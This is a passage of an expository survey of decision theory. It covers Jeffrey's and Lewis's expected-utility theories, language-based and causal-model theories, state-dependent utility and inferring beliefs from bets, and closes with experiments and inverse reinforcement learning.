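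According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events they feel cannot occur. Jeffrey considered it the main virtue of his theory that it makes no use of gambles "or of any other causal notion". The theory is still highly idealized, because Bolker's theorem needs infinitely many propositions so that each can be divided into more specific ones, for example by adding how a coin would land. This is easier to accept than assuming a seed that thrives where every seed fails, since people do toss coins and nobody has such a seed.

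The main axiom is averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, then "one or the other" can't be better than the better of the two or worse than the worse. Suppose someone would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology in Los Angeles than the Getty Museum. This person should rank visiting one or the other, without knowing which, between the two. How close it falls to each depends on how probable each visit is. If the first visit is worth 10, the second is worth 0, and "one or the other" is worth 8, then the first is four times as probable as the second.

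Jeffrey also needed an axiom called impartiality, which is harder to motivate, and he admitted that "The axiom is there because we need it". Suppose hail and blight would each ruin the crop, and the farmer thinks these equally bad. The farmer then compares "hail ruins the crop or the harvest is good" with "blight ruins the crop or the harvest is good". Preferring the second shows that the farmer thinks hail more probable than blight, because the crop is then more likely to be ruined if the first proposition is true than if the second is. Indifference shows that the farmer thinks them equally probable. Impartiality requires that if the farmer is indifferent in this comparison, the farmer remains indifferent whatever other proposition we use in place of the good harvest.

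Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous (free of sudden jumps) and satisfy both axioms, then some probabilities and desirabilities represent them. But more than one set of probabilities can represent the same preferences.

### One set of preferences, two sets of beliefs

Here are two descriptions of the same farmer, who cares only about the harvest:

| | First description | Second description |
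|---|---|---|
| Probability of a good harvest | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Value of a good harvest | 3 | 3 |
| Value of a bad harvest | −2 | −7 |
| Probability of a good harvest given seed A | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Value of sowing A | 1 | 1.4 |
| Probability of a good harvest given seed B | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Value of sowing B | −1 | −2.3 |

In the first description, the farmer is a pessimist who would not mind a bad harvest very much. In the second, the farmer is an optimist who dreads one. Both descriptions rank A above B, and they rank every other pair of propositions the same way too. The second description comes from the first by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + V/4, where V is its value in the first description, and replacing V with 1.75V ÷ (1 + V/4). A higher old value always gives a higher new value, so the ranking never changes. Both changes follow a general rule that Bradley states for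 all pairs of probability and value functions that fit the same preferences.

The two descriptions differ on whether a good harvest is more likely than a bad one. Someone who knew all of the farmer's preferences still couldn't tell which description was right. The ambiguity disappears only if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be, because the multiplier 1 + V/4 would then be negative for some propositions, and probabilities can't be negative.

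The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since they are traditionally wary of beliefs that can't be inferred from preferences. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory gets this exactly right, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine a person's beliefs. He thinks Savage's conditions determine them only because they are too strong. For those who want to determine beliefs uniquely, Joyce recommends adding axioms about which propositions the agent thinks more probable. Bradley gets the same result by including preferences among conditional statements, such as "if the summer is dry, the harvest will be good".

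How serious this problem is depends on what one takes probabilities to be. A realist can say that the farmer is either a pessimist or an optimist, and that preferences are not the only evidence of which. A constructivist, who thinks probabilities only summarize preferences, has to accept that there may be no fact about which the farmer is. On either view, the farmer can still choose between the seeds.

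### Doubts about what depends on what

A more serious objection to using P(S given A) is that it measures how far an act is *evidence* for a result. In Bradley's example, someone is thinking of eating at Chez Posh, a very expensive restaurant. Most people who eat there are rich, so the probability of being rich given that one eats there is high, and by Jeffrey's formula the person should go. But eating there only makes people poorer, so it is a bad choice for anyone who can't afford it.

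The philosopher David Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, argued that a theory of rational choice has to distinguish causes from evidence. He based this on cases of this kind and on Newcomb's problem, in which a choice is evidence for a reward that it does nothing to cause. Lewis admired Jeffrey's theory for its simplicity and power, but noted that it leaves out the idea that the best act is the one the agent believes will most tend to cause good results.

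Lewis's own theory puts that thought into the agent's beliefs. In the definition that *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* quotes from him, a dependency hypothesis is "a maximally specific proposition" about which of the things that matter to the agent its present acts can influence, and how. Exactly one dependency hypothesis is true, and the agent's present choice has no influence on which one it is. The agent may have no idea which it is, but it has a probability for each. If K stands for a dependency hypothesis, the expected utility of an act A is

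U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

The important difference from Jeffrey's formula is that P(K) doesn't depend on A.

A dependency hypothesis can give the chances of an act's possible outcomes instead of one definite outcome. Suppose the farmer considers two hypotheses. On the first, seed A suits the field and would have a 0.8 chance of a good harvest, against 0.4 for B. On the second, B suits the field and the chances are reversed. A good harvest is again worth 1 and a bad one 0. If the farmer gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.75, the expected utility of A is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, and that of B is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. The theory treats the farmer's uncertainty about what depends on the choice of seed like any other uncertainty about the world.

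When no chance is involved, dependency hypotheses look like the states in the farmer's true-by-definition table, such as "only A succeeds". Bradley sees both as ways of turning doubt about what an act yields into doubt about which state is actual. But Lewis doesn't need the fourteen imaginary functions as long as the agent already has probabilities and values to put into his formula, though the formula alone doesn't derive these from preferences. Armendt counts four versions of causal decision theory, including Lewis's, and set out to give the theory the kind of foundation its rivals already had.

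### Seeds and soil

In the lightning rod example, the formulas agree because a rod prevents fires. To see them disagree, suppose that families on poor land have always tended to sow seed A and families on good land seed B, and that children pick up the habit without knowing the reason. The choice of seed is then a symptom of the soil and has no effect on it. The farmer grew up on the farm but doesn't know whether its soil is good. Good soil is worth 100 and poor soil nothing, and seed A adds 5 on either kind. The farmer thinks the chance that the soil is good is 0.5 overall, 0.3 given that the farmer picks A, and 0.7 given B.

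| | Sow A | Sow B |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's formula | 0.3 × 100 + 5 = 35 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |
| Lewis's formula | 0.5 × 100 + 5 = 55 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |

B scores much higher on Jeffrey's formula, and A scores higher on Lewis's. Lewis seems to be right about this case, because the farmer gets 5 more by sowing A whatever the soil is like, and sowing B can't improve the soil. The figure of 70 measures how pleased the farmer should be to *learn* that he or she is going to sow B, since that would be a sign of good soil, but this isn't a reason to give up the extra 5.

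The formulas disagree only if the choice carries information about the soil that the farmer doesn't have before making it. Suppose the farmer notices a leaning towards A before deciding, and the soil affects the choice only through this leaning. The choice then provides no further information about the soil. The chance of good soil is 0.3 whichever seed the farmer sows, so A scores 35 and B scores 30 on both formulas. If the leaning is towards B instead, A scores 75 and B scores 70 on both. The farmer should sow A in either case.

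The example also requires the farmer to assign a probability to their own choice. The chances of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 are consistent only if the farmer thinks sowing A and sowing B are equally likely. This is natural in Jeffrey's theory, where acts are propositions like any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the agent then seems to assess its own options from a third-person perspective, which is arguably a weakness in a theory of how things look to the person choosing.

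One can keep Jeffrey's propositions without accepting his rule for choosing. Bradley describes a general version of causal decision theory that uses the probability that a state *would* obtain if the agent performed the act. Jeffrey's rule is the special case in which this probability equals the probability of the state given the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act in both evidential and causal decision theory, but causal decision theorists require the dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential.

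### Choices as programs

Jeffrey and Lewis both begin with an agent who can say what might happen, but Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, assume neither states nor outcomes. They point out that real choices "do not come equipped with states". People choose between things like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank", and work out for themselves what the relevant possibilities are. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2004) and Karni (2006) had already tried to do without states, but they put the agent's probabilities directly on outcomes, so they still assumed outcomes.

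The theory starts from a simple language with a finite number of basic choices, such as "sow A", and a finite number of tests, which are yes-or-no statements about the world, such as "the forecast is dry". The agent can combine these into programs of the form "if the forecast is dry, then sow A, else sow B", and can put one program inside another. At this stage, "sow A" is just a phrase, and the theory does not describe what happens when somebody does it.

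The main condition on preferences is the cancellation axiom. Suppose the farmer can sow A, sow B, plant potatoes or leave the field empty, and is considering four programs:

| Program | If the forecast is dry | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sow A | Leave the field empty |
| 2 | Sow B | Plant potatoes |
| 3 | Sow B | Leave the field empty |
| 4 | Sow A | Plant potatoes |

Programs 1 and 2 together contain the same choices as programs 3 and 4. If the forecast is dry, each pair has one A and one B. If it isn't, each pair has one empty field and one field of potatoes. So if the farmer likes program 1 at least as much as program 3, the axiom requires the farmer to like program 4 at least as much as program 2. Otherwise the farmer would be ranking one pair above another that contains the same choices.

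The general version of cancellation covers lists of any length. Take two lists with the same number of programs, where for every combination of answers to the tests, each basic choice appears equally often in both lists. If the agent likes each program in the first list, except the last, at least as much as its counterpart in the second, then it must like the last program in the second list at least as much as the last in the first. Lists of two give a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, as in the example, and lists of three give transitivity. Cancellation is stronger than these two principles combined, and Blume and colleagues give an example of preferences that satisfy both but violate cancellation.

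They prove that an agent with complete preferences satisfies the axiom if and only if there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which it maximizes expected utility. The states can be the combinations of answers to the tests, so three tests give at most eight states. The theorem can apply to just the few programs the agent is choosing between, so the agent doesn't have to rank every possible program.

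Preferences can also be incomplete, if they satisfy a slightly stronger form of the axiom. The theorem then produces a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function, rather than a single pair. The agent likes one program at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every pair in the set. Savage's first axiom rules out incomplete preferences.

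A version of the theorem in which the outcomes are sums of money shows how states can be derived from preferences. Suppose an investor prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Google, and prefers the shares to nothing. The investor's language has no tests. To represent these preferences with $50,000 and $0 as the only outcomes, the theorem constructs one state in which the shares bring in $50,000 and another in which they bring in nothing. We could call these states "Google is a good investment" and "Google is a bad investment", although the investor has no words for either.

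When the outcomes are not given in advance, the theorem's probabilities mean very little. The proof begins by giving each basic choice a score for each state. For example, sowing A after a dry forecast might add 6 to the total for any program that includes it. This score combines a probability with a utility, and the agent's preferences don't determine how to separate them. The 6 could be a 0.5 chance of something worth 12 or a 0.1 chance of something worth 60. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that speaking of beliefs and desires here makes sense only if there is some outside reason for choosing a particular set of outcomes. Without one, we can conclude from the theorem that the farmer's preferences are consistent, but not what the farmer believes about the weather.

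### Surgery or radiation

What the theory does explain well is how a choice can depend on the wording of the options. Blume and colleagues apply it to an experiment that Barbara McNeil and others published in 1982, in which people had to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group saw survival figures:

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Live through the treatment | 90 | 100 |
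| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

The other group saw the same figures stated as deaths. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during or just after the operation, 32 die within a year and 66 within five years. Of 100 who have radiation, none die during treatment, 23 die within a year and 78 within five years. In the first group, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent in the second.

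In Savage's framework, the two groups faced the same acts with the same consequences, so the difference in their choices is hard to explain except as a mistake. For Blume and colleagues, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are two different tests. In their terms, an agent's theory is the set of statements that the agent takes to be obviously true, and it includes the equivalence of these tests if the agent understands that they are equivalent. An agent whose theory leaves this out can consistently prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other. Some of this agent's states are impossible, such as one in which 90 of the 100 patients live and it is false that 10 die, but the agent hasn't noticed that they are impossible.

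Blume and colleagues also account for failures of logic. Few people can see at a glance that two complicated statements are equivalent, so they allow states in which a statement and its negation are both true, or in which neither is. An agent who can't follow the logic may still maximize expected utility over these states.

This makes expected utility a very lenient standard. A patient whose choice between surgery and radiation depends on the wording can be rational by this definition if the patient's theory doesn't include the fact that the wordings are equivalent. If the theory does include it, the cancellation axiom requires the patient to ignore the wording. Blume and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether people ought to recognize such equivalences.

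Schipper's analysis of the Ellsberg paradox showed that an observer can mistake a difference in how people see the problem for a violation of the axioms. Blume and colleagues make the same complaint about experiments in general, because an experimenter who turns a word problem into a table is testing the table along with the theory. Describing choices as programs makes the theory somewhat easier to test, since the experimenter doesn't have to guess the subject's states or outcomes. But the cancellation axiom depends on which tests the subject regards as equivalent, so the experimenter still has to know something about how the subject sees the world.

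### Acts described by their results

The theory of Blume and colleagues doesn't connect the phrase "sow A" with any particular result. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, connect choices to results by replacing basic choices with acts of the form do(φ), which means making the statement φ true. In their example, a policy-maker considering whether to raise the minimum wage to $15 chooses between do(the minimum wage is $15) and do(true). The second amounts to doing nothing, because "true" is always true.

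Describing an act this way leaves many of its effects open. The minimum wage will be $15, but businesses may close, or employers may replace workers with machines. Bjorndahl and Halpern adapt an idea from Robert Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals and assume that do(φ) takes the world to the closest state in which φ is true. The agent determines which state counts as closest. Two policy-makers with the same values and the same beliefs about the present economy could therefore disagree about the minimum wage because they expect it to have different effects.

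The agent's idea of closeness also comes from its preferences. Suppose a policy-maker compares three acts: raising the wage with no loss of jobs, raising it with a loss of jobs, and simply raising it. If the policy-maker prefers the first but is indifferent between the other two, he or she must understand "raise the wage" as including a loss of jobs. In general, one result is at least as close as another if the agent is indifferent between bringing about the first and bringing about "one or the other".

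Bjorndahl and Halpern add three axioms to cancellation and completeness. Making φ true when it is already true must be as good as doing nothing. Closeness must be transitive. Once the agent's language fully describes the present situation, an ambiguous act must be equivalent to one of the more precise acts it could stand for. If the agent's preferences satisfy all of these axioms, it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, utilities and idea of what is closest.

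The last of the added axioms rules out uncertainty about side effects. Suppose the policy-maker values a higher wage at 10 if no jobs are lost and at 0 if many are, and thinks these equally likely. Raising the wage is then worth 5, which doesn't match the value of either precise act. The policy-maker could satisfy the axiom only by having a term for whatever determines whether jobs are lost, such as "employers can afford it", and treating the uncertainty as being about the present. This is Savage's method of splitting the states, except that the agent must also have a name for each part.

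The theorem also requires preferences among impossible acts. To work out which states are closest, it uses the agent's preferences among acts that bring about complete descriptions of the world. If the farmer's language can describe the weather and the harvest, the farmer has to rank do(the summer is dry and the harvest is good) against do(the summer is wet and the harvest is good), though no farmer can do either. Bjorndahl and Halpern leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough. They also build their utilities by dividing scores by probabilities that they are free to choose, so the theorem doesn't determine how likely the agent thinks anything is.

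### What the agent still has to know

None of these theories requires the agent to know which state is actual, and Savage's didn't either. They differ over the other four kinds of knowledge, but in each case the agent needs only an opinion, which can be false.

| Theory | Which outcomes are possible | What each act yields in each state | How probable outcomes are given acts | How good outcomes are |
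|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Needed, but the list can be as coarse as the agent likes | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Lewis | Needed | Replaced by probabilities for dependency hypotheses | Needed within each hypothesis | Needed |
| Blume and colleagues | Not needed, but the agent must have names for its acts and tests | Constructed from preferences | Constructed from preferences | Constructed from preferences |
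| Bjorndahl and Halpern | Needed, as descriptions in the agent's language | Filled in by the agent's idea of the closest state | Constructed from preferences | Constructed from preferences |

The entries for the two theories based on language describe what a theorist has to assume, and may make the agent's task look easier than it is. It is hard to see how a farmer could come to prefer "sow A" to "sow B" without some thought of what might grow. But the theorems show that the farmer can be maximizing expected utility even if nobody has put these thoughts into a table.

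The agent's beliefs don't have to be correct either. Suppose that A actually fails on this field nine years in ten. A farmer who gives A a 0.7 chance of success and B a 0.5 chance should still sow A according to Jeffrey's formula. The same is true of Lewis's formula, even if every dependency hypothesis the farmer has considered is false. A policy-maker who wrongly believes that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate no jobs can still satisfy all of Bjorndahl and Halpern's axioms.

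## Inferring an agent's beliefs about consequences from its choices

On a belief-relative standard, the right act is the one that is best given what the agent believes, so a policy-maker with false beliefs about the minimum wage may still choose rationally. Applying this standard to another person requires knowing what that person thinks would follow from each act. One could ask, but economists have usually preferred to infer people's beliefs from their choices, because this should find the beliefs that people are ready to act on.

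### Causal beliefs from preferences

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, prove that preferences can reveal what an agent thinks causes what. They describe the world with two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables, such as the weather, depend only on things outside the model. Endogenous variables, such as whether a sprinkler is on and how the harvest turns out, depend on the exogenous ones and on each other. Each endogenous variable has an equation, for example "the harvest is good if the summer is wet or the sprinkler is on". The variables and their equations make up a causal model. An intervention overrides an endogenous variable's equation by setting the variable to some value, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Turning on the sprinkler can therefore improve the harvest, but making the harvest good doesn't turn on the sprinkler.

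The agent ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the summer is dry, turn on the sprinkler". Suppose a farmer compares that instruction with "if the summer is dry, turn on the sprinkler and make the harvest good". A farmer who is indifferent between them seems to think that the sprinkler would be enough, since the extra intervention adds nothing. A farmer who prefers the second instruction doesn't think so. Halpern and Piermont build the whole causal model out of comparisons like this one, using five axioms:

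1. Cancellation, the condition that Blume and colleagues introduced for programs.
2. Model uniqueness. For each setting of the exogenous variables, the agent takes seriously at most one complete description of how things stand before it acts. The agent can be unsure about the weather but not about the equations.
3. Definiteness. After any intervention, every other variable has some value that passes the indifference test.
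4. Centeredness. Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
5. Recursivity. Causes don't run in circles. If the sprinkler affects the harvest, the harvest doesn't affect the sprinkler.

An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the agent maximizes expected utility under some causal model, some probabilities for the exogenous variables, and some utilities for the outcomes.

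More than one causal model may fit an agent's choices. Suppose the model includes a variable for whether a rainbow appears over the field, but the farmer doesn't care about rainbows. He is then indifferent to adding a rainbow or ruling one out, so his choices can't show whether he thinks sprinklers cause rainbows. For the exogenous settings that the agent thinks possible, the causal model is unique if and only if exactly one value passes the test each time. This requires the agent to care at least a little about every variable in the model.

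The theorem has some familiar limitations. As in Bjorndahl and Halpern's theory, the farmer has to rank acts that nobody can perform, such as simply making the harvest good. A farmer who isn't sure whether sprinklers work has to treat the doubt as an exogenous variable, much as Savage split the states. The uniqueness result covers only the causal model. Utilities are assigned to complete descriptions of the world, which include the weather, so a good harvest can be worth more in a dry summer than in a wet one, and the farmer's choices therefore don't determine a unique set of probabilities.

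Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, infers an agent's causal beliefs from its bets. The agent first chooses a policy that fixes some variables, then bets money on the others. By Schenone's definition, the agent believes that education causes earnings if fixing education at a PhD instead of a college degree changes its beliefs about earnings while every other variable stays fixed. Schenone's axioms yield a unique diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. However, bets reveal beliefs only if money is worth the same in every state, as Savage assumed.

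Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, instead study how an agent's choices change when it sees different data. They imagine a doctor considering a drug that reduces plaques in the brain. Both plaques and tangles of protein often accompany Alzheimer's disease. In an invented record of 80 patients, 50 percent of those without plaque are healthy, compared with 40 percent of those with it. A doctor who thinks that plaque causes tangles will conclude from these figures that the drug helps, and will prescribe it. But among patients with tangles, 30 percent of those with plaque are healthy, compared with 20 percent of those without it. Among patients without tangles, the figures are 70 and 60 percent. A doctor who thinks that tangles come first will adjust for them. Because half of the patients have tangles, this doctor expects removing plaque to lower the share of healthy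 patients from 50 to 40 percent. Given enough different datasets, an observer can work out the parts of the doctor's causal diagram that affect her predictions.

### Opposite beliefs behind the same bets

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and who thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers to pay her $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She will pay at most $10,000 for the policy, because she has little use for money that she can't enjoy with her husband. An observer who assumes that she values money equally whether or not he recovers will conclude that she gives paralysis a 10 percent chance, when she actually gives it 90 percent.

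| | Her real beliefs and values | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he recovers | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value of an extra dollar if he recovers | 81 | 9 |
| Probability × value | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Probability that he stays paralysed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of an extra dollar if he stays paralysed | 1 | 9 |
| Probability × value | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On both descriptions, a bet that pays *a* dollars if he recovers and *b* dollars if he doesn't is worth 8.1*a* + 0.9*b*, so we can't tell from his choices between such bets which description is true. More generally, we can replace each state's probability p(s) with any other positive probability q(s), as long as we also multiply the utilities in that state by p(s) ÷ q(s). The two changes cancel out, so every act keeps its value. We can do the same for Halpern and Piermont's farmer, so his preferences may show that he trusts the sprinkler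 without showing how likely he thinks a dry summer is.

A ratio of 81 to 1 is extreme, but a ratio of three to one led an observer to infer twice the probability that the farmer actually assigned to a dry summer. An observer who makes such errors can still predict the wife's bets correctly, but the errors matter to someone who wants to use her opinion. In Tsakas's example, the husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80 percent, and the employer relies on what the wife seems to believe.

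Some cases of this kind violate Savage's axioms, but others satisfy them. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers a husband betting on whether his wife will survive an operation, and varies how her death would change his attitude to money. Suppose he thinks the chances are even. If her death would make him more cautious, so that the utility of x dollars fell from x to the square root of x, he would rather bet on her survival when the prize is $100 (a utility of 100 against 10) but on her death when it is 25 cents (0.5 against 0.25). This violates P4, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event he prefers to bet on. If her death would make him give up worldly things and prefer less money to more, he violates P3. But if it would only halve the utility he gets from each dollar, he satisfies all seven axioms, and an observer will conclude that he thinks survival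 twice as likely as death. He also satisfies them if her death would make him stop caring about money altogether, and the observer will then conclude that he is certain she will survive.

The probability function in Savage's theorem is unique only if utility doesn't depend on the state of the world, and the axioms can't guarantee that. According to Baccelli, the only safe conclusion about belief from bets alone is that the agent gives a nonzero probability to any event if it cares what it would win should that event happen.

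### Aumann's letter

The example of the sick wife comes from Robert Aumann's letter to Savage of 8 January 1971, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) credits both Drèze, in 1961, and Aumann with spelling out the difficulty, including that probabilities are no longer unique once utility may depend on the state.

Savage replied that Aumann had described the consequences in too little detail. The husband either wins $50 and has his wife, or wins $50 and has lost her, and the value of each of these outcomes need not change with the state. Savage had made the same move with the bathing suit and the tennis racket. It also brings back the impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation succeeded" even if the operation fails. Savage granted that it might seem grotesque to say that he wouldn't mind being hanged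 so long as it did no damage to his health or reputation, but he thought such language was worth adopting so that the theory could deal with the danger of being hanged. He also pointed out that he had written his pages on small worlds with such difficulties in mind. His remark about living with the problem until something better came along comes from this exchange.

Baccelli objects that Savage's reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition. If we may always add the state to the consequence, state-dependence can never make P3 or P4 fail. Yet insurance economists find it natural to say that people value money differently when they are ill. The reply does protect the formula, since the husband can still maximize expected utility over the fuller consequences, but it doesn't help an observer who has only the husband's bets to go on.

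### Ways to separate belief from value

Drèze's own solution was to look at agents who can influence the events they bet on, such as an archer betting that she will hit a target. What these agents do to bring an event about is further evidence of how much they value it. But the husband cannot influence the outcome of the operation. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that even when agents have influence, an observer who sees only how they bet cannot in general infer their beliefs.

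*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) adds imaginary choices in which the probabilities are given. For example, the paralysed man's wife imagines that he has an even chance of recovery, and chooses between an extra dollar if he recovers and a larger sum if he doesn't. With the values in the table, she is indifferent when the larger sum is $81. Her own probabilities don't affect this choice, so it shows that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. In her real bets, she is indifferent between $1 if he recovers and $9 if he doesn't. Dividing 9 by 81 gives odds of one to nine, so she actually believes he has a 10 percent chance of recovery.

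The method assumes that her ranking of prizes within each state is the same in the imaginary choices as in the real ones. In the full theory, she must also compare a lottery in which her husband probably recovers with one in which he probably doesn't, a choice no experimenter can offer her. Baccelli thinks every complete solution must similarly use preferences that go beyond observable choices. Even with such preferences, the method can't fully describe the beliefs of a husband who would stop caring about everything.

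Tsakas tries to get by with ordinary bets, by having the wife bet on something else. Suppose her husband enters a trial in which he has an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo, without knowing that he is in it. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which pill he took, so her bets on the pill reveal what she believes about it. Say she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10 to 30 percent. Then by Bayes' rule her probability that he took the placebo is 0.25 if he recovers and 0.5625 if he doesn't. The observer learns these two numbers from her bets and already knows that the overall chance of a placebo is 0.5. If r is her overall probability of recovery in the trial,

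0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5

so r = 0.2. Her probability of recovery on the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, and this is what she believed before anybody mentioned a trial.

If there is no trial, the observer can use a doctor's opinion instead, provided that the wife knows there is an even chance that the doctor is a charlatan. The observer still has to assume that she doesn't care about the pill or the doctor for their own sake, and that she revises her probabilities correctly. The observer can't use bets to confirm the first assumption, and the same was true of Savage's. The advantage of Tsakas's method is that the observer can pick the side question after seeing what the agent cares about, and so choose one where the assumption is believable.

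### Whether any behaviour would count as rational

Suppose a farmer sows gravel. If he is certain that gravel grows and that seed doesn't, sowing gravel maximizes his expected utility. Any act maximizes expected utility if we suppose the agent is certain that it leads to the best outcome and that every alternative leads to the worst. The belief-relative definition then seems empty, because nothing anyone does could show that they were irrational.

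This objection is correct for a single act. Ellis and Thysen make the same point about their own theory when they write that "without any restrictions on belief distortion, testing would be impossible". There are three replies, and some answer more of the objection than others.

A pattern of choices can violate the axioms even though a single choice can't. Suppose a farmer would rather never run his sprinkler than run it only in dry summers, but would rather run it every summer than only in wet ones. For dry summers, his first choice favours "off" and his second favours "on". This violates cancellation, so no beliefs about sprinklers can explain both choices. But perhaps he hates having to check the weather, and if we count that nuisance as part of the consequence, his choices are consistent. Choices can therefore violate the axioms only if the observer fixes the options and consequences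 in advance, and Schipper's reading of the Ellsberg paradox has already shown how easily an observer gets those wrong.

Another reply is to measure the agent's beliefs separately. If the farmer says that nothing grows on gravel, and bets accordingly on his neighbour's field, then he doesn't hold the beliefs that would make his own choice rational. This reply is only as reliable as the method used to measure the beliefs. When the agent has a stake in the answer, ordinary bets are misleading, and something like Tsakas's side question is needed instead.

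I think the most useful reply is to change only the agent's information, because learning a new fact about consequences should not change a person's tastes. If the farmer reads a report on gravel and switches to seed, his earlier belief about gravel explains his original choice better than a love of gravel does.

How much the objection matters also depends on what beliefs are. For a realist, there is a fact about whether the farmer thinks gravel grows, so he can count as irrational under the definition even if nobody can prove what he believes. The objection is more serious for a constructivist, who can appeal only to the farmer's preferences.

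### Experiments that change information

In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, Robert Jensen (2010) asked eighth-grade boys in the Dominican Republic what they expected to earn with different amounts of schooling. They thought finishing secondary school would raise their earnings very little, although earnings data showed large gains. Jensen then gave boys at randomly selected schools the measured figures. Over the next four years, the informed boys completed on average 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school than boys at the other schools.

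The figures didn't make school cheaper or create jobs. At least some of the boys who dropped out were acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs, though someone who looked only at how many dropped out might have called them lazy or impatient. Beliefs weren't the only factor, since the poorest boys gained little from the information, probably because their families couldn't afford to act on it. A visitor who talks about the value of school may also encourage boys regardless of the figures. And the boys had to interpret the figures causally, because a gap in earnings between people with more and less schooling isn't necessarily caused by schooling.

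York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, tested whether people pay attention to that difference. Participants read that men who help with household chores are healthier than men who don't. Some were told that chores are good exercise. Others were told that men who care about equality also tend to care about their health, and so both do the chores and eat better. Both groups saw the same statistics, but participants were much more willing to recommend chores for the sake of health when chores were described as the cause of better health. This is what Lewis's formula requires, and it is hard to explain by a difference in tastes, since both groups were choosing for the same goal.

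In those experiments, the participants received the causal story along with the facts, whereas Ambuehl and Thysen (2024), in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, had people choose between rival stories. In 2023, 485 students in Zurich completed 25 rounds in which they could spend money on an action that might or might not raise a bonus. Two or three advisers each offered a causal diagram, a recommended amount to spend and a promise of what the student would earn. Exactly one adviser had the right diagram. The students could look at charts of how the variables were correlated, which were enough to rule out the wrong diagrams, and they were paid according to the true mechanism.

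| | Zurich students | US general population |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently found the right diagram | Almost 40% | 5% |
| Made no effective use of the correlations | 45% | 75% |
| Followed the adviser who recommended spending least | 30% | 40% |
| Followed the adviser who promised most | 15% | Over 40% |

The rows overlap because the last two describe how people chose and the second describes what they failed to use. The American participants did a shorter, simpler version.

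Ambuehl and Thysen ran a second experiment with 279 students, in which they hid parts of the problem. In some rounds the students saw the correlations but no promises or recommendations, and in others it was the reverse. The estimated shares of students who could use the data were similar to those in the first experiment, which suggests that the estimates don't depend much on the method used to get them.

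These results help answer the charge of emptiness because they could have come out differently. A model with only three types of people (those who find the right diagram, those who follow the biggest promise and those who spend least) predicted choices in rounds not used to fit it more than 95 percent as well as a model with 111 types. A model with one type did less than 50 percent as well. If the explanation were only that people hold some belief or other, there would be no reason to expect three types to predict these choices.

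But the experiment doesn't fully separate belief from value either. It shows which rule people follow, but people can follow the same rule for different reasons. A student who follows the cheapest adviser may believe that adviser, or may believe nobody and prefer not to pay for something he doesn't understand. Ambuehl and Thysen lean towards the second explanation, caution. People who follow the adviser with the biggest promise may be fooling themselves or may just enjoy hoping. State-dependent utility doesn't cause this ambiguity, because the money was worth the same whichever adviser was right.

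### Programs that infer goals from behaviour

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to write programs that infer what people want from what they do. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, finds the goals that best explain a person's actions, and early versions treated mistakes as random noise. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine (2018) assumed instead that people who seem to act oddly may be choosing almost perfectly given a mistaken belief about what their actions do. Their program first estimated how people thought the controls worked, using tasks where their goals were known. It could then use that estimate to infer unknown goals from people's actions, or to replace a command with one that would have the effect the person expected. They tested this in simulations and with 12 people who had to land a simulated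 spacecraft.

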